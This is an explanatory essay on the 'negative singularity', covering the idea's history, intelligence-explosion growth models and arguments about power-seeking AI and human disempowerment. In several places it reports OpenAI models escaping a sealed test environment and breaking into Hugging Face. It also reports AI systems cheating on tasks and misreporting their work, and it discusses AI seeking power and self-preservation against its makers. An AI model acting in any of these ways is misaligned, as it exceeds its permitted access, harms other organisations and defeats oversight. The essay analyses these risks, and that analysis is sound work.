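# Negative singularity: whether advanced AI could go irreversibly wrong, and whether governance principles can prevent it

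## What a negative singularity means

A negative singularity is the arrival of artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds human ability in general, with an outcome that is very bad for humanity and that nobody can reverse. The broader term, "the singularity", covers that arrival and the change in human affairs that follows it, good or bad. Some writers expect the change to cure all diseases and end poverty. Others expect it to cause human extinction, and many think that either outcome is possible and that what people do beforehand will help determine which one happens. Nearly everything written on the subject concerns an outcome that has not happened, so the evidence is indirect, and much depends on how the terms are defined.

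### From Good's machine to Wood's two futures

The basic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not mean this as a warning. But he wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People sometimes quote the passage without that condition, which makes it read as a plain promise.

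In mathematics, a "singularity" is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or is otherwise no longer well behaved. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann applied the word to technological progress, which seemed to be nearing a point "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied it to superhuman intelligence in a 1983 article and then in a widely read lecture. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Unlike Good, he also discussed the dangers, writing that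 the change might be a runaway "beyond any hope of control" and that human extinction was one possible result.

Vinge thought nobody could prevent the singularity. He argued that each advance in automation gives its owner such an economic and military advantage that banning the technology merely ensures someone else gets it first.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the idea as an argument whose steps can be challenged one by one. He distinguished AI at least as intelligent as an average human, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human (AI+), and AI as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse (AI++). He argued that each level would lead to the next "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision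 not to go ahead. Chalmers thought that defeaters of motivation were the most likely obstacle to a singularity. Proposals to stop or slow AI depend on how much choice humans have, and his view leaves more room for choice than Vinge allowed, though he doubted that active prevention could hold indefinitely.

Chalmers declined to say whether the result would be good, because he separated what is good for us and the people we care about from what is good from a neutral standpoint. Replacing all humans with machines would plausibly be bad for us, but someone who thinks that the value of a life rises with its intelligence and complexity could argue that it would be good from the neutral standpoint. A negative singularity is one that is bad for humanity, so an outcome in which machines flourish and people vanish counts as negative even if an impartial observer would call it good.

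The origin of the exact phrase is unclear. The contrast behind it, between a good singularity and a bad one, took shape in the early 2000s around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the institute to July 2000. Its first stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, asked whether a mind of human level or above would be helpful or hostile. In June 2002, a contributor to a mailing list expected either "a successful Singularity or the extinction of humanity" in a post titled *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*. Later online discussion of the institute used the words "negative Singularity" well before the futurist David Wood put them at the front of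 a book.

In *The Singularity Principles* (Transpolitica, 2022), Wood, who has chaired discussions at the London Futurists group since 2008, defines the Singularity as the emergence of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) and the transformation of the human condition that comes with it. He offers 21 principles intended to make "a positive singularity rather than a negative singularity" more likely. He thinks the solution needs economic incentives, legal frameworks and political oversight as well as a clever technical design.

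### The dispute over the word

"Singularity" has never had one agreed meaning. The LessWrong Wiki, an online forum's encyclopedia, sorts the usage into schools. The futurist Ray Kurzweil extrapolates trends in technological growth and predicts a singularity in 2045. Vinge emphasises that nobody can foresee the actions of an agent cleverer than themselves, so the future past that point is unpredictable. Good's followers mean the feedback loop in which machines improve machines. Chalmers adds a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence become infinite, but notes that the laws of physics are an obstacle to this. The idea has also long had critics. In 1998, the organiser of *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* invited 34 people to comment; thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them.

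The argument reached the general press in July 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Days later its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". He expected the result to be "hugely positive", according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026). Elon Musk agreed that the singularity had come. Altman had written an essay called "The Gentle Singularity" a year earlier, which Fortune (2025) read as placing him among those who expect a slow or slowish "takeoff", the point at which AI begins to improve itself.

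Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter disagreed with him in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). On their definition, which they credit to Vinge, a singularity needs machine intelligence that exceeds ours and repeatedly improves itself. They argue that current systems don't improve themselves, because a language model's parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, do not change while it runs. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. Making a better one takes another training run, which people start. They also hold that it makes no sense to ask whether machine intelligence exceeds ours, because machines beat people at some tasks and fail at others that any child can do, and no single scale covers both.

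The point about fixed parameters is weaker than it looks, because Good and Chalmers described machines that design their successors, and a model with fixed parameters can in principle help to design the next model. The objection therefore depends on the further claim that people still start and steer each round, which could gradually stop being true. Vinge's definition was also broader than the one the Sydney paper attributes to him, since two of his four routes involve enhanced humans. As for the objection that intelligence has no single scale, Chalmers had granted that someone might deny that any single property deserves the name "intelligence". He proposed to measure it by behaviour alone, because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whatever went on inside them.

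In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, used a different threshold. He said that escaping the test environment was one part of what a singularity would involve, but that the models had not set their own goals or become able to sustain themselves, and that OpenAI could still shut them down. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) describes two South African experts who agreed on what would count as a singularity but disagreed on whether it had begun.

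A broad definition of "singularity", close to Wood's, is best for discussing irreversible harm. It covers AI that exceeds human ability in general, and what follows. It leaves open how fast the change happens and whether machines improve themselves or people improve them. If Altman is right that the singularity has begun gradually, its outcome is still undecided.

### Three ways it could end badly

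The clearest example of a negative singularity is human extinction, which could happen even if the AI were not hostile. Chalmers describes a powerful system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, and he would not expect people to survive alongside it in the long run. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, but within a few centuries Europe was more populous than before. Extinction would kill two or three times as large a share of people and leave no survivors to rebuild the population.

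After an irreversible collapse of civilisation, some people would survive, but without working institutions or industry, or the means to rebuild them. Germany and Japan were in ruins in 1945 but rebuilt within a generation, because many skilled people were still alive and countries with intact factories could send food and machines. A collapse becomes irreversible when those sources of repair are gone too, or when something keeps the survivors from using them. This is the hardest of the three endpoints to establish, since survivors would have a very long time to try again.

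Permanent disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of influence over its own future, even if people survive. Vinge suspected that extinction might not be the most frightening possibility, and pointed to the different ways in which people treat animals. A zoo animal may eat well and live long, but it has no say in whether the zoo stays open. People can also lose influence under a dictatorship or a military occupation, but they can recover from these. The German occupation of much of Europe ended after a few years because armies outside it could still fight, and Spain's dictatorship gave way after its ruler died. Disempowerment would be permanent if no outside power could break it and its rulers did not age. Some people might not mind a comfortable version, but it still belongs on the list because those who did mind could not change it.

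Many serious harms fall short of all three. Mass unemployment, a war fought with autonomous weapons, or a cyberattack that closes hospitals for weeks could each be a disaster without being a negative singularity, if people could still recover from it.

### Recourse

Those disasters differ from the endpoints because they leave people recourse, the practical ability to notice a bad outcome, stop it and restore what was lost. If a kettle has a faulty switch, customers report shocks, the maker traces the fault and recalls the model, and owners get their money back. Someone may have died, and nothing restores that loss for them or their family. But society as a whole keeps its recourse, because the kettles leave the shops and the next design has a better switch. By contrast, American hunters killed passenger pigeons in enormous numbers in the nineteenth century, and the last known bird died in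 a zoo in 1914. People noticed and regretted the loss, but neither fining the hunters nor passing a perfect conservation law in 1915 could have brought the species back.

A small yearly risk is more serious when the outcome cannot be reversed. If a product has a 1 per cent chance each year of a fault that forces a recall, its maker should expect about one recall in a century, and would probably learn enough from it to make another less likely. If a technology has a 1 per cent chance each year of ending in something irreversible, the chance of avoiding that outcome for a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Societies have learned to govern boilers, aircraft and medicines largely by studying accidents that they survived. To prevent an irreversible outcome, they would have to get the precautions right before the first accident.

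Any part of recourse can fail. People may not notice the harm in time, or may notice it but be unable to act. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. It isn't necessarily permanent, and if people regain control soon enough, they may be able to repair the damage.

### The vocabulary of control

Measures against a bad outcome either prevent the harm or remedy it afterward. Preventive measures include tests that a system must pass, permits, limits on what a developer may build, and orders to halt. Remedies include compensation, punishment, shutdown and recovery, and they work only if recourse is still possible after the harm. Damages, for example, require a working court, someone to pay them and someone to receive them.

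Governance principles are general statements of how people should develop AI, such as "Maintain human oversight", one of Wood's 21. Nobody has to obey a principle until a law or contract turns it into a binding rule, which names who must do what and gives some authority the power to enforce it. A company that ignores a principle loses at most some reputation, but one that breaks a binding rule can be fined or lose its permission to operate.

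Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. It differs from misuse, in which the system does what a user with harmful intentions wants. Misalignment varies in severity, and most cases are only a nuisance. The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard the label can be to apply. The models were pursuing the goal OpenAI gave them, which was to complete a test, but nobody at OpenAI wanted them to attack another company in the process. Riemer and Peter, in the University of Sydney article, blame a failure of security governance and object to talk of an AI "going rogue", which in their view excuses the engineers. The two diagnoses are compatible, since a system can pursue an unintended aim through a security gap that its developer should have closed.

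"Transparency" covers three activities that are easily confused. Disclosure means revealing what a developer does, as when OpenAI made the break-in public. Monitoring means recording what a system does, for instance by logging every command an AI agent runs. Interpretability means trying to see how a system works inside, by tracing which internal calculations produced a given answer. A developer could publish every document it holds and log every command, and still be unable to explain why its model broke into another company's servers.

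## How AI could speed up its own development

Good's intelligence explosion depended on machines that design better machines, and AI companies now use their systems for much of the work of building the next ones. People still set the goals and start the training runs, but they hand over a growing share of the work in between. An intelligence explosion, meaning a speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, would follow only if each generation of systems contributed enough to research on the next to outweigh everything that slows research down.

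Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the fullest recent case that AI could speed up its own development, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Some of them work at OpenAI or at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both companies are trying to automate AI research and development (R&D). Others, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are academics who have long warned about the dangers of AI.

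### The loop, step by step

The loop starts when AI systems take over research tasks, such as writing training code, running experiments and deciding which results to follow up. They improve AI software, including the training data, the algorithms and the code that runs a finished model. The company then uses the improved system for the next round of research. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can start using an improved system almost at once, whereas better chips require factories that take years to build.

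An improved AI system increases the effective research workforce, meaning the number of human researchers who would be needed to do the same work. If the new software needs half as much computing per task, the same computers can run twice as many copies. The system may also work faster or complete tasks its predecessor could not.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large this workforce could become. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models generated about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. The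 estimate assumes that a system as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power than today's systems, and it includes computing power now used to serve customers.

Other technologies have also helped to improve themselves. Engineers have used computers to design better computer chips for decades without setting off runaway progress. But human engineers still did much of that work, and their numbers didn't double whenever the chips improved. If AI did nearly all AI research, each improvement would speed up nearly every step towards the next.

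### A model of the loop

To work out when the loop would accelerate, Chan and colleagues borrow a model that economists use for innovation. They apply it to the period after full automation, when AI does all the research. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software and E for effective research labour. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where dA/dt is the rate at which efficiency improves. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

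After full automation, software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Replacing E with A and dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If λ is larger than β, every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress fades. The ratio r = λ/β is the "returns to research effort", the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates when r is above 1.

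Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.5. Once software is ten times as efficient, progress is 10^0.2, or about 1.6, times as fast as it was at the start. After another tenfold gain, it is about 2.5 times as fast as at the start. Now suppose λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, so r is 0.8. A tenfold gain in efficiency then slows progress to 10^(−0.1), or about 0.8, times its previous pace. Software would keep improving, but each tenfold gain would take longer than the last.

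In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, and use them to project how fast progress could accelerate. Averaged over the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of A then multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only about 76 per cent as long. The pace rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. By a recent estimate, software improvements alone now double training efficiency roughly every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, the first nine take about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

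The 17 months begin at full automation, which has not happened. The projection also assumes that r stays constant and that computing power and data don't run short. Continuing the same calculation gives infinite efficiency less than two months after the pace has risen tenfold. That is impossible, so the model must fail at some point, but nobody knows whether that would be before or after the tenfold increase.

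### Diminishing returns

The estimates of r are uncertain enough to allow either outcome. Their 90 per cent credible intervals run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the authors who had published in each subfield, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas also helped. AI companies also greatly expanded their computing power during the same years, so some of the gains credited to research may have come from bigger machines. In that case, r would be lower once the supply of machines stopped growing. Most estimates also ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, which makes the estimates of r too low.

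The speed of the projection depends on both the ratio of λ to β and the difference between them. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their progress by about 2.6. In the standard version of the model, λ is at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. If λ were 0.70 and β were 0.505, r would be the same as in the projection, but the tenfold pace would arrive after about 32 months instead of 17.

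Sceptics have long doubted that returns from self-improvement would hold up. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists objections by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who argued in 2016 that an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable. He argued that self-improvement may bring diminishing returns, that intelligence may have an upper limit, and that a dog with a faster brain still wouldn't play chess. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that the hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Good ideas usually become harder to find, and a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, so he thinks proponents need strong evidence before anyone should expect long-lasting acceleration.

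Estimates of r with such wide intervals are not strong evidence of that kind. But the record of other fields doesn't rule out an explosion either. In farming, drug development and computer hardware, sustaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. Those researchers were people, and a better drug did not produce more chemists. In AI research, a discovery could enlarge the workforce that makes the next one, which is why the model compares λ with β instead of looking at β alone.

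Walsh's dog example raises a separate doubt about treating better software as equivalent to more researchers, since many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one. Chan and colleagues accept this but think it could make an intelligence explosion more likely. If talent matters more than numbers, a gain in ability would increase the effective workforce by more than their model allows.

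### Computing power and data

Researchers test ideas by running experiments on computers, and a company's stock of computers would stay nearly fixed while its software improved explosively. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If it can, the condition for an explosion is still roughly that r exceeds 1. If thinking and computing are complements, like drivers and lorries, extra automated researchers would soon add little because they would lack computers for their experiments. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

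One study used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how the mix of computing and staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. It had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The study estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when companies readily swap one input for the other and 0 when they cannot swap them at all. The estimate was 2.58 using raw computing power and −0.10 using the number of experiments near the size of a company's largest models. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two results differ because, although computing became cheaper, the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages.

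Whether a shortage of computing power would stop an intelligence explosion depends largely on how well small experiments predict what will work at full scale. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and automated researchers might do it better, but nobody has shown how far that can go. More efficient software doesn't remove the problem by itself, because it helps experiments and full-size training runs in the same proportion.

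The data are too weak to choose between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had no year-by-year record of research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs 10 per cent. An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a changing ratio could distort both results.

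Some software improvements also make a big difference only on large computers. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings much larger gains when computing power is plentiful than when it is scarce. A company that discovered many new algorithms might therefore get little use from them until it had bigger computers. But researchers may have found so many methods of this kind because they expected their computers to keep growing, and they might find different ones if that growth stopped.

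Training data could run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers get around the shortage by letting a model attempt problems and learn from whether it succeeded. This method suits AI research well because an AI agent can change training code and measure the result, whereas in biology, testing an idea may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

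### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose that two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by slightly less than half. Progress takes off for a while and then stalls on the part that AI cannot help with, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures, where checking is expensive.

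A spurt could still be large, and AI might learn to do the remaining tasks before the spurt ended. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough overcomes such bottlenecks. But they acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain difficult, or on how much those tasks would slow the rest.

AI could also become very good at the optimisation problems that speed up AI research but remain mediocre at work whose success is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably bring breakthroughs in mathematics and software but slow progress elsewhere, unless the narrow systems discovered something that carried over to everything else, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

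### The time each round takes

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and a larger workforce doesn't automatically shorten the wait. In the growth model A changes continuously, so any r above 1 sends it to infinity at a definite date. Real systems improve in steps. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, worked out what difference the steps make. (He uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which is not the same quantity as λ/β, though both pass 1 at the same point.)

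Suppose the first round of improvement takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many rounds then fit into four years, so even a small fixed gain per round would add up without limit. But if every round takes at least a week, only about fifty fit into a year, and finite gains from those rounds can't add up to infinity. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time per round can approach zero. Some changes, such as rewriting the software tools around a model, take seconds, but their gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while automation shortened each round, then settle into steady exponential growth at a much higher rate, and eventually level off.

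Ord's result makes a mathematical singularity unlikely but still allows an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, because compressing years of progress into months does not require infinite growth. He points out that even if AI research became ten times faster and never accelerated again, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. He also shows that measurements over a short period cannot establish which path the loop is on. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, yet the same pattern could continue forever without reaching infinity.

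Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that greater intelligence can't remove the time experiments take. A more intelligent scientist can choose better experiments, for example, but can't make cells grow faster. Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, simulated agents that search for useful discoveries by testing hypotheses. An agent's intelligence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was the probability that it would choose the most promising hypothesis instead of picking one at random. In theory, an agent scoring 0.9 can finish at most nine times as fast as one scoring 0.1, and in the simulations it finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast. When each test took 100 times as long, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 when tests were quick.

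The simulation illustrates this argument but does little to test it. Luuk fixed the time per test in advance, and the ceiling of nine is the ratio between the two intelligence scores he compared. Real laboratories can also run many tests at once. Luuk accepts that the limit largely does not apply to purely digital work. Most AI research is digital, so apart from long training runs, his argument applies less to the loop than to what a superhuman system could do afterwards in medicine or manufacturing.

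### Where the loop stands now

Developers' own figures suggest that AI does far more of the work of developing AI than it did in early 2025. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's count, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that Anthropic's systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic notes in its September 2026 post on these measurements that it used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

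AI can write a large share of the code without making a large contribution to progress. AI systems still disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport what they did, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. Estimates of how much AI speeds people up vary widely. In a trial in early 2025, experienced programmers were slower with AI than without it. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. In a survey by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, technical workers put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Most of these numbers are people's impressions of their own productivity.

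Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to check whether the loop can already sustain itself, meaning that AI alone could keep progress accelerating without more people or more computers. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The loop sustains itself when three numbers multiplied together exceed 1:

- the return to research, which has the same form as r and which they set at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year;
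- the gain in capability from better algorithms, which they put at 6.5;
- the gain in research effort from one more point on the index, for which they had almost no direct evidence.

Each extra point would have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise research productivity by at least that much.

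They estimated the actual gain by spreading the fourfold productivity increase that Anthropic staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that gave no clear benefit at the time, and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives about 9 per cent a point, and they think even this is too high. A gain of 15 per cent a point would have made staff about nine times as productive. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but is getting stronger. Chan and colleagues think that gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

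The conclusion depends heavily on its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold each year, rather than threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent and the 9 per cent gain would exceed it. But if AI had made staff only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4 per cent a point, below both thresholds. In a July article for METR (2026), two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The evidence favours "not yet", but not by a wide margin.

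### When AI research could be fully automated

Chan and colleagues rely partly on METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continued, by mid-2028 AI would complete research projects that take a skilled person several months. Chan and colleagues call this extrapolation tentative, but they think people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within the next few years. Ord warns against reading too much into the measure, because a system could complete every kind of task in METR's tests perfectly and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

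Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and one of Chan's co-authors, gave a 60 per cent chance in May 2026 that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without human help. In August 2025, METR asked a panel whether the growth rate of effective compute (computing power combined with software efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record of prediction) gave 8 per cent. These forecasts are compatible, because AI could become able to build its successor without much acceleration if experiments or training runs slowed progress. The panel also answered before developers had published most of the figures from 2026, and might give higher numbers now.

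Public opposition could also slow the loop. Cunningham and colleagues note that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such resistance would matter most if AI progress kept depending on more computing power.

### Fast progress and bad progress

An intelligence explosion would not necessarily be a negative singularity. It could bring forward medical cures by years or decades, and a slow transition could still end with people losing their influence over the future. An explosion makes a bad outcome more likely if dangerous abilities arrive faster than the means to deal with them. In an example from Chan and colleagues, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. In cybersecurity the gap may be smaller,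 because software can find and repair weaknesses about as quickly as other software can exploit them.

A misaligned system that helps build its successor could pass on its aims, and people may lose both the opportunity and the skill to notice as they do less of the research. Ord adds that larger jumps in capability between successive systems would give society less chance to learn from the harm that moderately capable systems cause.

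Automated researchers could also work on safety, and a company might assign many of them to it. But much of what protects people, such as lawmaking, doesn't run on computers and may not speed up along with AI. If AI progress became ten times faster and a legislature still took two years to pass a law, AI would advance as much in that time as it would in twenty years at today's pace.

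## How a bad outcome could become irreversible

A law that comes a few years late usually still works. Smog killed thousands of Londoners in December 1952, and although Parliament did not pass the Clean Air Act until 1956, the city's air still improved. Recourse consists of four abilities: noticing a problem, agreeing to act, being able to act, and restoring what was lost. London had all four. People could see the smog, Parliament could agree on a response, the government could make households and factories burn cleaner fuel, and the air cleared once they did. A delay in noticing or agreeing can make an outcome irreversible by using up the time in which action would still have worked.

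In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide a disaster into four steps: the initial failure, its spread, the failure to stop it and the failure to recover. They ask for separate evidence at each step. Evidence that AI could cause a financial crash or a regional war, for example, doesn't show that it could cause extinction. Because people live in so many places and conditions, anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction has to explain why nobody would survive. If the claim is instead that humanity could be permanently disempowered, they have to explain why people who are alive, and perhaps comfortable, could never take back the decisions they had handed over.

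People could lose all four abilities to misaligned AI systems or to a small group that uses AI to seize power. They could also lose these abilities gradually, by coming to depend on AI without anyone planning it.

### Misaligned systems that gain power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out a six-premise argument about misaligned AI systems. He worried about systems that, unlike radioactive contamination, would adapt to attempts to clean up the problem, because they make plans and understand what power would let them do. Whatever its goal, such a system could usually pursue it better with more money and computers, and with nobody able to switch it off.

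He gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true, and asked whether every premise would come true by 2070.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Developers can affordably build systems that plan, understand power and beat the best people at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power against their makers' wishes are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive | 40% |
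| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, with effects on the scale of $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly everyone has lost power for good | 40% |
| 6. That loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Even if Carlsmith's first four premises all came true, people could still have recourse. Multiplying his probabilities for those premises implies a 13.5 per cent chance that misaligned systems would do damage on the trillion-dollar scale by 2070. He estimated that people would avoid permanent disempowerment in 60 per cent of those cases. Premise 5 covers the other 40 per cent, in which recourse would fail.

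### Whether the multiplication misleads

Small changes to the inputs have a large effect on the result. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities raises it to 12 per cent, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to about 2 per cent. Few people could say whether their confidence in premise 3 was 40 or 50 per cent.

Such chains can also be systematically biased. Yudkowsky describes a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone splits a prediction into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and gets a small product almost regardless of the subject. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Even odds at each stage gave Trump a 2 per cent chance of the nomination, which he went on to win. One common mistake is to forget that the probability of each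 step should assume the earlier steps have happened. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his odds at the fourth should rise. Similarly, if misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage, developers and governments have failed to prevent it, and they may be more likely to fail again.

People can also make the opposite mistake and find a detailed story more convincing than a bare claim, even though every added detail makes the story less probable. Writing out the steps helps guard against this. Carlsmith warned that he was attaching subjective numbers to imprecise claims, and he added an appendix on the problems of multi-step arguments. His chain of steps leaves out misuse and gradual dependence, so multiplying the probabilities would not give the total risk even if each one were correct.

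The calculation is more useful for showing where people disagree than for its result. Someone impressed by progress since 2021 might set premise 1 at 100 per cent, but that would raise the product only to 8 per cent. Premises 3 and 5 have the lowest probabilities, and most of the dispute is about whether developers can build capable systems that don't seek power (premise 3) and whether people could recover if developers failed (premise 5).

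### Whether capable systems would seek power

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended two claims that support premise 3. The "orthogonality thesis" holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that agents with very different final goals would find some of the same things useful, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

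In a review essay with the same title as Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) argued that Bostrom had shown only that a bad outcome was possible, while writing as if it were likely. He objected that many things are possible "in principle" but nobody worries about them. He argued that most possible minds may be indifferent to people, but developers don't pick minds at random. They build and teach them, and the systems then develop through contact with the human world. He also pointed out that Bostrom expected a "broad spectrum" of agents to seek resources and self-preservation, but didn't say whether that meant 90 per cent of them or 1 per cent.

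Goertzel doubted that self-preservation would help a system win a contest with others. A system with the goal of preserving itself would have fewer successors to choose from than a system without that goal, which could design whatever successor was most powerful. This is a fair objection to treating self-preservation as universal, but it offers people little reassurance. The winners would be the systems that produced the most powerful successors, whatever those successors did to anyone else.

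Three years earlier, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel had said that rearranging every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse seemed a stupid goal. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, replied that it was stupid only by the standards of human goals, and that a system with that goal could pursue it very intelligently. His reply defends the orthogonality thesis as a point of logic, but it doesn't answer Goertzel's question about which goals real developers are likely to produce.

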